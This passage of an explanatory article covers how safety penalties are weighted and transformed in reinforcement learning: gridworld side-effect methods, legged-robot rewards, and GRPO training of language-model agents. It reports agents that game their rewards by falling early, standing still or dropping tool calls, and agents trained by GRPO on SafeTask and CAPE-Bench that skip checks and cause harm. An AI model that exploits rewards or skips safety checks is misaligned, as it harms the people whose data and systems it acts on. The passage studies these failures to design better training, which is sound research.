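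SEBA assumes that safety returns are never positive. But undoing a change earns +1 under the potential-based reward, and SEBA turns that into −1. The researchers noticed the mismatch after SEBA performed poorly.

The table gives average scores during training for the original rewards and for a safety reward 100 times as large.

| Gridworld | Plain sum | Threshold | SFELLA | Plain sum, ×100 | Threshold, ×100 | SFELLA, ×100 |
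|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | 10.8 | −10.3 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

With the original rewards, SFELLA did better than the threshold method during training in every gridworld except Sokoban. After training, the two methods scored practically the same in the other three gridworlds. In Sokoban, the threshold agents scored 40 and the SFELLA agents averaged 4.4. An agent that pushes the box into the corner scores −4, so an average of 4.4 suggests that only about 19 of the 100 SFELLA agents learned the careful solution.

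Smith and colleagues had expected SFELLA to cope better than the threshold method when rewards were rescaled. For the safety reward, they report 5 wins and 2 losses for SFELLA in 16 cases, although their table marks 6 significant wins. They call this evidence mixed. For the task reward, the table shows 10 wins and 5 losses. But these scores come from training. After training, rescaling the task reward made almost no difference to the threshold agents, because they never weigh task reward against safety.

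The most surprising result is that the plain sum, with the safety reward multiplied by 100, beat both other methods during training in all four gridworlds. After training, it matched the best score in three of them and came within 0.1 points of it in UnbreakableBottles. A larger penalty weight was enough to solve these problems without any transform.

A careful agent can finish these tasks with almost no net safety penalty, for example by carrying one bottle at a time or closing the doors behind it. This is probably why a large weight didn't cause inaction. The safety penalty therefore works much like a failure penalty, and the experiments provide little evidence about tasks in which every useful policy accumulates safety penalties.

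The threshold agents sometimes became paralysed in BreakableBottles. An agent that has picked up both bottles can't put one down, and every move towards the destination could make it drop one. Random exploratory moves during training added to the risk, so every action that would finish the job fell short of the safety threshold. The agent stayed where it was, because the lost time affected only the task return, which came second to safety. In some runs, the task score stalled at around episode 2,000 and recovered only at around episode 4,000. By then the agents were exploring less and no longer got into this position. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, which may be why its agents learned faster.

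To test whether smoothness explained the faster learning, the researchers rounded the returns before applying SFELLA. Rounding the safety return to the nearest 100 cut the BreakableBottles score from about 6.5 to 1.4, and rounding the task return the same way cut it to −40. However, this isn't a good test of smoothness, because rounding so coarsely turns any return between −50 and 50 into zero and removes most of the information about an objective.

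A separate experiment compared SFELLA with MORE in a task where an agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When a step on the gold square was worth 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent spent 40. The MORE agent went for gold less often once the gold square was worth more than about 0.4, because further gains add almost nothing on its curve.

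### Single rewards and vector rewards

All these methods give the agent rewards as a vector, with one number for each objective. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that a single number is sufficient. They said it can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a method for maximising a single reward is more general than methods for special cases.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reply in a post on the Alignment Forum that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise and that suitable weights can be hard to find. In their work on side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with a single reward than with several. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023) summarises the wider case against relying on a single reward.

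The forum post also argues that the agent can't receive a single threshold-based reward until the episode ends, because later penalties might push the total back below the threshold. This delay is avoidable if the state includes the accumulated rewards. The agent can then receive each change in the transformed total as it happens, and lose the reward if the total falls back below the threshold.

Its argument about changing preferences is stronger. When the designer changes the trade-off, an agent trained on a single number has to relearn its policy, while one that has learned separate returns for a range of policies can immediately switch to a more suitable one. For example, a hospital could make its delivery robots more cautious during visiting hours without retraining them.

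Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that vector methods usually need more computation and have been studied far less. The methods can also fail in ways that ordinary Q-learning doesn't. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows that these methods may settle on a dominated policy in environments with random transitions. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) warns that small errors in the Q-values can also change which action the agent selects. Thresholds are especially sensitive to these errors, because an estimate just below the threshold can rule out an otherwise excellent action.

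More recently, Michailidis and colleagues tried to find balanced policies without requiring weights. They used Lorenz dominance, a rule from the study of income inequality, which sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. Returns of (8, 0) give running totals of 0 and 8, while (5, 3) gives 3 and 8, so the second policy dominates. They tested the method on planning transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, where each objective was the benefit to a different group of people.

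Lorenz dominance suits that problem because all the returns have the same unit. For the delivery robot, the wall route has running totals of −2.2 and 4.5, so it dominates the straight route, which has −10.8 and −2.6. But if the designer divides every cost by ten, the totals become −0.2 and 6.5 for the wall route and −1.1 and 7.1 for the straight route, and neither dominates the other.

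## Transforming the objective to limit what penalties can take away

Curves that magnify losses give accumulated penalties more weight. Designers of legged robots, whose rewards include many small penalties, usually transform the objective to do the opposite, so that the penalties can reduce the reward for walking but not outweigh it.

### When falling pays

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained a four-legged robot with a typical reward of this kind, a year before the same group's late-starting robot. Two of the reward's nine terms give up to 1 for moving at the commanded speed and up to 0.5 for turning at the commanded rate. Both shrink as the error grows, following exp(−error²/0.25). Most of the other terms are penalties, such as 4 times the square of the body's vertical speed and 0.05 times the squares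 of its roll and pitch rates. The weights are multiplied by the step length, so these are rewards per second. The robot acts 50 times a second for up to 20 seconds, and the episode ends early if its body hits the ground.

An untrained robot stumbles. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s, but the robot moves at 0.3 m/s, veers at 0.5 rad/s, bounces at 0.3 m/s and rocks at 1 rad/s in both roll and pitch. Leaving out the other terms, it earns:

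| Term | Reward per second |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.14 |
| Turning | 0.18 |
| Bouncing | −0.36 |
| Rocking | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.14 |

With γ = 0.99, stumbling for 20 seconds has a return of −0.27, and falling over after half a second has a return of −0.06. A good gait would have a return of nearly 3, so the objective correctly ranks it above both. But an agent that can't yet walk gets a higher return by falling sooner, and training may teach it to do that, much as the grid-world agent takes the −1 exit to escape its step penalties.

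*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows how early termination affects optimization when a pendulum has to balance upright. When the objective consisted of costs, early termination created a false optimum where ending the episode sooner avoided further costs. With positive rewards, early termination removed local optima instead. The paper therefore suggests using rewards rather than costs by default when episodes can end early.

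An alive bonus, a constant reward for every step survived, can make the total positive. A bonus of 0.2 per second would turn the stumbling robot's −0.14 into 0.06. Two gaits that last equally long keep the same difference in return, so the bonus discards no information. However, the designer has to guess how large the penalties will get, and the robot also collects the bonus for standing still.

Positive rewards can make a robot too cautious. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), the robot tended to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling, and with an exponential tracking reward alone it never crossed them. With the curve above, a stationary robot still gets 37% of the maximum speed reward when the command is 0.5 m/s, and 2% when it is 1 m/s. The designers added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command. The usual remedy is to reward reaching a goal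 position, but their robot could not track its position.

Time limits need separate treatment, since reaching one is not a failure. When an episode ended because of a time limit rather than a fall, Rudin and colleagues adjusted the last reward by adding the estimated value of continuing. This correction raised total reward by roughly 10–20%.

### Clipping the total at zero

Clipping replaces each step's total $r$ with $\max(0,r)$. No step can then lower the return, so falling early can't raise it. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, a documentation page for a variant of the software that Rudin and colleagues released, lists an option to use only positive rewards, which is on by default. (The 2021 paper itself does not mention clipping.)

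Clipping removes all differences between negative totals. The stumbling robot receives 0 whether its total is −0.14 or −5, so a small improvement in its forward speed doesn't change its reward unless it brings the total above zero. If the total stays negative for every gait it tries, the robot can't learn from the reward which gaits are better.

Transforming the objective can also change which gait is best. Suppose two gaits both earn a task reward of 1 per step for ten steps. The smooth gait has a penalty of 0.5 at every step. The jolting gait has a penalty of 0.1 on each of the first nine steps and 20 on the tenth.

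| Gait | Plain sum | Clipped at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Jolting | −10.9 | 8.1 |

Clipping limits the penalty at each step to the task reward for that step, so the agent loses less reward if it does its damage in a few steps. A designer who wants a large penalty for one dangerous event has to add it after the clipping.

Clipping a single term does less harm than clipping the total reward. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* gives the example of an efficiency reward that divides forward speed by motor power and has a minimum of zero. This term is zero whether the robot moves backward slowly or quickly, but the other terms can still differ between the two cases.

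### Multiplying the task reward by a penalty factor

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, were concerned that a robot might abandon its task or end the episode early if penalties overwhelmed the task reward. They used

$$r=r_{\text{task}}\;e^{\,0.02\,r_{\text{aux}}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the sum of the positive tracking terms and $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the sum of the penalties, a negative number. When the penalties add up to −10, the robot keeps 82% of its task reward. At −50 it keeps 37%, and at −200 it keeps 2%.

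Penalties now remove a percentage of the task reward, so the amount a penalty removes depends on how much the robot is earning. A robot that earns almost nothing loses almost nothing by thrashing about. Each further unit of penalty also removes less than the one before. Going from −10 to −11 removes 1.6% of the full task reward, but going from −200 to −201 removes only 0.04%.

With multiplication, a robot can't gain by ending the episode early, but it can still gain by standing still. At a command of 0.5 m/s on the tracking curve above, and ignoring the turning reward, a robot that stands still and incurs no penalties earns 37% of the speed reward. Walking perfectly earns less than that once the penalties fall below −50, so there is still a break-even point.

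Margolis and Agrawal also designed their penalties not to oppose the task. They wanted an operator to be able to set the width of the robot's stance, but rewarding a fixed distance between the feet would have penalised fast turns, which require the feet to move sideways relative to each other. They therefore adjusted the target foot positions for the commanded speed and turning rate.

*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) defines the reward as a survival term, either 0 or 1, multiplied by an energy and torque term between 0 and 1. The survival term is 1 only while the robot keeps its centre of mass close to a reference trajectory, so saving energy earns no reward once the robot leaves that trajectory.

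### Bounding each penalty separately

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, wanted one policy that would use little energy at any speed. They found that an earlier design, which subtracted squared tracking errors and raw motor power, trained unstably across speeds. Both quantities can grow without limit, and a weight on power that suits one speed is wrong for another. They replaced the power penalty with a reward between 0 and 1:

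$$R_{\text{en}}=\exp\left(-\frac{\text{motor power}}{1000\,|v|+500\,|\omega|}\right),$$

where $v$ is the forward speed and ω the turning rate. Walking straight at 1 m/s on 300 watts scores 0.74. Using the same power at half the speed scores 0.55. The whole reward is $(R_{\text{motion}}+\alpha R_{\text{en}})\,e^{-R_{\text{aux}}}$, so the remaining penalties, such as those for collisions and rapid joint movements, still act by multiplication.

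With a bounded term, the designer knows in advance the most it can take away, here α. Perfect speed tracking is worth 1. If the other terms are equal, no energy saving can make up for losing all of that reward when α is 1 or less, but a large enough saving can when α is 1.5.

The experiments fit this arithmetic. At α = 1, a Unitree Go1 robot walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones, although nobody had specified a gait. At α = 1.5, the simulated robot stopped moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s. At α = 0, it bounced on all four legs at every speed. Liang and colleagues report that α = 1 worked in all their experiments, including those with a second type of robot.

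The exponential gives very wasteful gaits nearly the same score, 0.05 at 3,000 joules per metre and 0.002 at 6,000. But the other terms still affect the reward when this one is close to zero, whereas under clipping a single large penalty can remove the effect of every other term. The next table shows the reward for a step with task reward $r$ and one penalty $p$ under each rule.

| Task reward, penalty | Plain sum $r-p$ | Clipped | Multiplied $r\,e^{-p}$ | Bounded $r+e^{-p}$ |
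|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 1, 10 | −9 | 0 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 0.1, 2 | −1.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

In the third row, only the bounded rule still gives a clear reward for progress. In the fourth row, a robot that barely moves gets 0.71 under the bounded rule, which is more than a robot that tracks perfectly would get under the plain sum. The higher total is harmless in itself, but 0.61 of it comes from keeping the penalty low, so the robot has less reason to start walking.

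### Constraints as Terminations

A fall takes away all the reward the robot could still have earned. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, apply a milder version of this to every safety limit. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, works as follows at each step:

1. Measure how far the robot exceeds each limit. A joint torque of 4 N·m against a limit of 3 is a violation of 1.
2. Divide by a running average of the largest violations in recent batches of training data, and cap the result at 1. If that average is 4, the result is 0.25.
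3. Multiply by the highest termination probability allowed for that limit. If this is 0.25, the result is 0.0625.
4. Take the largest result across all the limits as the termination probability δ.
5. Multiply the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

The simulation itself carries on. Only the return that the training algorithm calculates is smaller, as if the episode had ended with probability δ.

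Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so its return without violations is 100. One violation with δ = 0.0625 at the start reduces the return to 94, and the same violation at every step reduces it to 13. The method requires nonnegative rewards, which Chane-Sane and colleagues assume. If rewards could be negative, a violation could raise the return by reducing future losses, just as a fall can.

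The running average in the second step tightens the limits over time. As the largest violations shrink from 4 N·m to 1 N·m, the termination probability for an excess of 1 N·m rises from a quarter of the maximum to the full maximum. For most limits, the researchers also raised that maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They set it to 1 from the start for knee and body collisions and for excessive foot forces.

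Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. Constraints as Terminations earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their version of Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, an existing method for constrained problems, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot earned nothing. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

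They then tested the policies on a real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. One version used an ordinary tracking reward. Another also treated the commanded speed as a constraint, with a tolerance of 0.2 m/s. A third applied its style rules, such as keeping the body level, on every terrain instead of only on flat ground.

| Version | Stairs, facing forward | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average time over torque limit |
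|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Tracking constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style rules always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The robot trained with a tracking reward often did not attempt the stairs sideways. Limiting each penalty had not removed the advantage of standing still, because a robot that stands still safely keeps all its future reward. Under the tracking constraint, standing still is a violation. Success at taking the stairs sideways doubled, but the robot exceeded its torque limit about three times as often. The third version did badly because it required the robot to keep its body level, which is impossible while climbing a platform as high as its body, however reward and penalty are combined.

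### Relaxed logarithmic barriers

The logarithmic penalties in the constraint method for seven different robots are undefined beyond a limit. Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, avoid this by switching to a quadratic curve near the limit. If $z$ is the distance to the limit, negative once the robot has crossed it, the barrier reward is

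$$B(z)=\begin{cases}\log z & z>\delta\\[2pt] \log\delta-\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac{z-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2-1\right] & z\le\delta.\end{cases}$$

Here δ is a small distance, not a probability. The two pieces meet with the same value and slope. For δ = 0.1, before weighting:

| Distance to the limit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier reward | −0.7 | −2.3 | −3.8 | −6.3 | −26.3 |
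| Slope | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

Unlike the exponential and clipped rewards, the barrier reward gives a stronger signal the further the robot strays. But it has no lower bound, so it brings back the incentive to fall early. Kim and colleagues prevent this with two critics, networks that estimate future reward. One covers the barrier terms, and the other covers the remaining terms, including a penalty for ending the episode. The algorithm puts both estimates on a common scale before adding them with equal weight, so a burst of barrier penalties can't outweigh the penalty for ending the episode. This scaling discards the overall size of the barrier penalties, so doubling them all would leave training practically unchanged.

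The barriers also cover the commanded velocity, so a robot that ignores its command breaks a limit. With these rewards, a 45-kg robot galloped at 4.67 m/s and climbed a 58-cm step. Halving or doubling δ did not noticeably change how well it followed commands, although extreme values led to odd movements such as exaggerated foot lifting.

### Charging only beyond a budget

The remedies so far apply at each step. Other methods penalize the agent only when an episode's total cost exceeds a budget. If the state includes the remaining budget, as in *Saute RL*, the delivery robot can take a shortcut past a queue when it has used 1 of its 5 units and wait for a gap when it has used 4.

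Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, give the agent its accumulated cost, which carries the same information when the budget is fixed. They divide each penalty by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discounting, and they analyse three ways of charging for an overrun. For a 40-step trip with a budget of 5 and a weight of 1, the total penalties are:

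| Total cost of the trip | Charge for the whole cost | Charge for the excess | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 40 |

The fixed charge limits how often trips go over budget, and the excess charge limits how far over they go on average. If the weight is infinite, no trip may go over budget.

A finite weight can also give a guarantee. If the charge covers the whole cost, the probability of exceeding the budget $d$ is at most $\alpha$ whenever

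$$\lambda\ge\frac{\Psi^*-\bar\Psi}{\alpha d},$$

where $\Psi^*$ is the best task return without any limit and $\bar\Psi$ is the best return of a policy that never exceeds the budget. In the concourse these are 8.2 for the straight route and 6.7 for the wall, if the wall route always stays within budget. Keeping overruns to one trip in twenty then takes a weight of at most 1.5/(0.05 × 5) = 6.

A long job can exceed the budget, just as it can exceed a safety threshold, so a robot under a strict limit may have to stop halfway. The policy also needs the budget as an input, which Yu and colleagues list among the drawbacks of this approach.

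### Beyond the limit

A weakness of many of these methods is that worse violations add little or no signal once the agent reaches the limit. Clipping treats all negative totals alike, and exponentials flatten out. Constraints as Terminations caps each violation and counts only the worst one, so breaking a second limit less severely adds no penalty. Under the fixed penalty, a delivery robot that has already exceeded its limit has no more reason to avoid people, and its highest-reward route may go straight through the crowd.

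The relaxed barrier and the excess charge avoid this because they keep growing, but that growth also means they can outweigh the task reward again. A designer who expects severe violations can keep a separate penalty for them outside the bounded part of the reward and size it like any other failure penalty.

### A barrier and a plain cost penalty compared

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) compares a budget-based rule with an ordinary cost penalty in SafeDarkRoom. In this gridworld, the agent sees only its own position and must find a goal while avoiding hazards. It has up to 30 steps per episode and improves by using its record of earlier episodes, without further training.

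The plain penalty and the barrier both adjust the probabilities of actions, not the reward. The plain penalty multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the predicted future cost. The barrier multiplies it by $e^{-\beta\max(0,\,Q-T)}$, where $T$ is the remaining budget plus a 25% margin, so it does not penalize actions with $Q \le T$. The researchers trained one agent with each rule at β = 1 and then varied β without retraining.

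| β | Return, penalty | Return, barrier | Cost, penalty | Cost, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.780 | 2.043 | 1.816 |
| 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.765 | 1.972 | 1.800 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.769 | 1.833 | 1.750 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.593 | 1.633 | 1.489 |
| 5 | 0.434 | 0.382 | 1.379 | 1.057 |
| 10 | 0.128 | 0.218 | 0.859 | 0.948 |

At β = 1, the barrier earned 21% more return than the penalty at a slightly lower cost. Kwon and colleagues note that neither rule is best at every β, since the barrier has the lower return at 5 and the higher cost at 10. But the same β need not have the same effect under both rules, so a comparison at equal cost is fairer. If we interpolate between the rows, the barrier has the higher return at every cost both rules reach. At a cost of 1.379, for example, it would return about 0.54, compared with 0.434 for the penalty.

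The barrier still provides a signal past the limit here. If every available action exceeds $T$, subtracting $T$ from all of them changes nothing once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so the barrier becomes the plain penalty. Even so, both agents lost most of their return when β was large. The comparison covers only one small environment, and it supports not penalizing actions within the limit more directly than it supports any particular reward formula.

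This kind of budget rule also depends on accurate cost predictions. Kwon and colleagues' full method, which adds a learned model of the environment during training, earned higher returns than the same agent without a barrier in four of five environments. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where cost fell by 81% but return fell by 39%. The learned model made its largest prediction errors there. On about a fifth of decisions with budget left, none of the candidate actions appeared to fit within it, and sampling up to 16 candidates hardly helped.

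## Penalties and reward normalisation in language-model training

A penalty of 10 in a robot's reward lowers its return by 10. Language-model training often rescales rewards before using them, so doubling a penalty may change almost nothing, and a tiny penalty may have a large effect.

A widely used algorithm of this kind is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a scoring rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then standardises the rewards within the group:

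$$z_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. The group average does the job of a critic, which saves training a second network. For an agent that uses tools, an "answer" is a whole episode, and every token the model wrote in it gets the same score.

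### Why a large penalty stops growing

Suppose $G$ answers would all earn the same reward, but one of them breaks a rule and loses $p$. The average falls by $p/G$, so the violator is $p(G-1)/G$ below it and the others are $p/G$ above it. The standard deviation is $p\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing by it gives

$$z_{\text{violator}}=-\sqrt{G-1},\qquad z_{\text{others}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

When responses in a group differ only in whether they receive a fixed penalty, normalising their rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. In a group of $G$ responses with $k$ violators, each violator scores $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each of the others scores $\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. With one violator in a group of eight, these scores are −2.65 and 0.38, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000.

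If the other attempts' rewards differ slightly, the size of the penalty has some effect, but that effect shrinks as the penalty grows. For example, of eight attempts at a task, four act directly and succeed, earning a reward of 1. Three check for hazards first and earn 0.9, because checking takes extra tool calls. The eighth acts directly and causes harm, except in the last row of the table, where it also succeeds.

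| Reward for causing harm | Harmful attempt | Direct success | Success after checking | Gap between the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.64 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| −4 | −2.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| −8 | −2.65 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| −100 | −2.65 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| No harm in the group | – | 0.77 | −1.29 | 2.07 |

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, prove that as the penalty grows, the normalised scores in any group containing both violations and other answers approach fixed limits. The gaps among the other answers shrink in inverse proportion to the penalty, but these answers keep their order, so checking always scores slightly below direct success.

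The last row matters more for training. When nothing goes wrong, rewards in the group differ only by the penalty for checking. Standardising rescales that difference to unit variance, so the scores would be the same if the penalty were 0.001 instead of 0.1.

GRPO's normalisation of rewards within each group can train a model towards the behaviour with the lower average reward. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight checks, and each of the other seven has a 10% chance of causing harm. If harm earns −1 and acting directly without harm earns 1, acting directly earns 0.8 on average, while checking earns 0.9. But 48% of groups contain no harm, and in those the checking attempt gets a normalised score of −2.65. Even with an infinite penalty for harm, it usually scores only about 0.4 or 0.6 in the other groups. Its average score is then −1.03, so GRPO trains the model not to check.

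Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a violation. With 32 attempts and the same hazard rate, the lone checker's average score under an infinite penalty is +0.10. It drops to −0.94 if the hazard rate is 5%.

### Penalties per token and per tool call

Designers often penalise language models for long answers. *DLER* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds a length term to the correctness reward and then applies GRPO to the sum. On an easy prompt where every answer is correct, only length differs, so the longest answers get strongly negative scores however small the weight on length. The same happens on a hard prompt where every answer is wrong, which worsens the inaction trap that Li and Shi described. Reducing the weight helps only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

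In *Step-GRPO* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from about 0.82 to 0.74 as a fixed token penalty shortened its answers. The paper's own method, which penalises length relative to the rest of the group, cut answers from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 while accuracy stayed near 0.82. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a more sudden failure, in which answer length and accuracy drop together. It leaves GRPO unchanged and proposes efficiency rewards that apply only to correct answers.

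When each tool call is penalised, a model can avoid the penalty by never calling a tool, much as an agent penalised for unsafe movement can avoid it by standing still. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports this behaviour with OTC-PO, an earlier method that rewards models for using fewer calls. A 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 calls per episode after step 300, but the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training can discourage a model from exploring tools, so it never learns when they are useful.

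The remedies resemble the budget rules for robots. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and the model is penalised only for calls beyond that. *CARE-PO* also bases its penalty on a call budget, which depends on the difficulty of the task and stays fixed during training. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, five of its six model settings used fewer calls than the untrained model and succeeded more often. The sixth matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. Over half of the reduction in calls came from episodes in which the untrained model had reached its maximum number of calls, and almost all of those episodes had failed.

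### Rare hazards in harmless requests

A penalty on each call can also make an agent less safe, because safety checks are calls. Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 simulated office and computing jobs, to study this. Every request is harmless, but about one episode in eight contains a hidden hazard. In one task, the agent has to delete three old database tables. Only a check can reveal whether a nightly job still depends on them, or whether they hold prices that managers entered by hand and that exist nowhere else.

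The direct route usually takes two calls and the careful route seven. At the median fee of 0.05 per call, the careful route adds 0.25 in call fees, plus a separate fee for verification. In a typical task, causing a catastrophe sets the episode's reward to −0.7.

Dong and colleagues trained three small open models on SafeTask and on an adapted version of CAPE-Bench, where the hidden fact is whether an action needs permission. The table shows first the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm, then the percentage of hazard-free episodes in which it completed the task. Lagrangian GRPO uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the harm rate.

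| Benchmark and model (harm / completion) | Before training | GRPO | Lagrangian GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 / 96.7 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 99.1 / 99.4 | 66.5 / 99.0 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 / 88.2 | 99.3 / 98.9 | 97.2 / 97.8 | 81.6 / 94.1 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 / 95.9 | 99.0 / 99.5 | 96.8 / 95.8 | 56.9 / 94.8 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 / 64.8 | 86.3 / 85.9 | 91.4 / 95.3 | 0.0 / 94.9 |
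| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 / 66.3 | 86.1 / 84.6 | 71.5 / 83.4 | 27.9 / 74.6 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 / 85.0 | 98.6 / 98.7 | 67.6 / 98.6 | 25.4 / 96.1 |

GRPO made every model more harmful, but both benchmarks were built to include an incentive for this. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask job only if acting directly earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe route. On CAPE-Bench, they set the reward deducted for checking so that acting directly earned 0.10 more. The results therefore show what happens when the average reward favours the risky route, but not how often this occurs in real training.

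Multiplying all negative rewards by 4 or 8 hardly helped. On SafeTask, Qwen3-8B's harm rate was 98.6% with a multiplier of 4 and 94.3% with 8, and the other two models ended at about 95% and 96%. Where harm fell, the agents were not checking more often.

Dong and colleagues give two reasons: standardising cancels the larger penalty, and GRPO still compares policies by their average reward. The second reason seems weak for the eightfold penalty. With a typical harm cost of 0.7 and the average hazard rate of 12.4%, that penalty lowers the average reward for acting directly by about 7 × 0.7 × 0.124 = 0.61. This is twice the largest advantage that acting directly could have had, so checking should have had the higher average reward on a typical job.

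Standardising is therefore the more likely cause, though perhaps not the only one. The untrained models avoided harm in only 8–21% of hazardous SafeTask episodes, and training lasted 40 steps, so the algorithm had few good examples to reinforce. The published comparisons don't include an agent trained with the larger penalty but without standardising, which would help to separate these causes.

### An exponential utility after standardising

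TAP (Tail-Aware Post-training) replaces average reward with an exponential utility, a loss-averse curve like those in the gridworld experiments. Suppose harm carries a penalty of 1.5 and has a 10% chance of happening. A check that removes this risk is worth up to 0.15 by average reward and up to 0.53 under the utility $-e^{-2r}$.

In training, TAP standardises the rewards as GRPO does and then computes

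$$w_i=\frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}},\qquad A_i=1-G\,w_i,$$

where $A_i$ replaces $z_i$ as the score for answer $i$. In the first row of the earlier group of eight, the harmful attempt now scores −6.87 instead of −2.64. Direct success and success after checking both score 0.98, so the fee for checking almost disappears.

Dong and colleagues standardise first because the curve has less effect when rewards are close together, as they tend to be late in training. Without this step, harm on SafeTask was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B, 90.8% for OLMo-3-7B and 99.6% for Gemma-3-4B.

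But standardising first also weakens the link between the formula and anyone's attitude to risk. The formula penalises the worst answer in the group, whether it caused a catastrophe or only lost reward by running a check. In a group of eight with no harm, the only answer that runs a check scores −6.87 under TAP and −2.65 under GRPO.

This may be one reason TAP worked better on CAPE-Bench. There, Dong and colleagues made 40% of training episodes hazardous so that every group would contain some, and reweighted the episodes to represent a hazard rate of 10%. On SafeTask, they left the hazards at their natural rate.

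Qwen3-8B improved most on CAPE-Bench, where it learned to ask for permission almost every time. It also improved on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the customer may withdraw a request. Harm on these tasks was 51.2% before training, 55.2% with GRPO and 3.1% with TAP, but the TAP agent completed only 20% of the tasks.

On SafeTask, all three models remained unsafe. The TAP version of Qwen3-8B still caused harm in two-thirds of hazardous episodes. Over 16 runs of the same request, with hazards at their usual rate, it had a 59.8% chance of causing harm at least once. For OLMo-3-7B, telling the untrained model to be careful reduced harm to 80.0%, slightly lower than the 81.6% with TAP. Most of the results come from a single training run.

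Risk aversion reduces reward when risks are worth taking. In a simulation with historical US investment returns, TAP almost always chose Treasury bills and earned 3.3% a year, while GRPO chose shares and earned 12.2%.

### TherapyGym and a penalty weight that mattered

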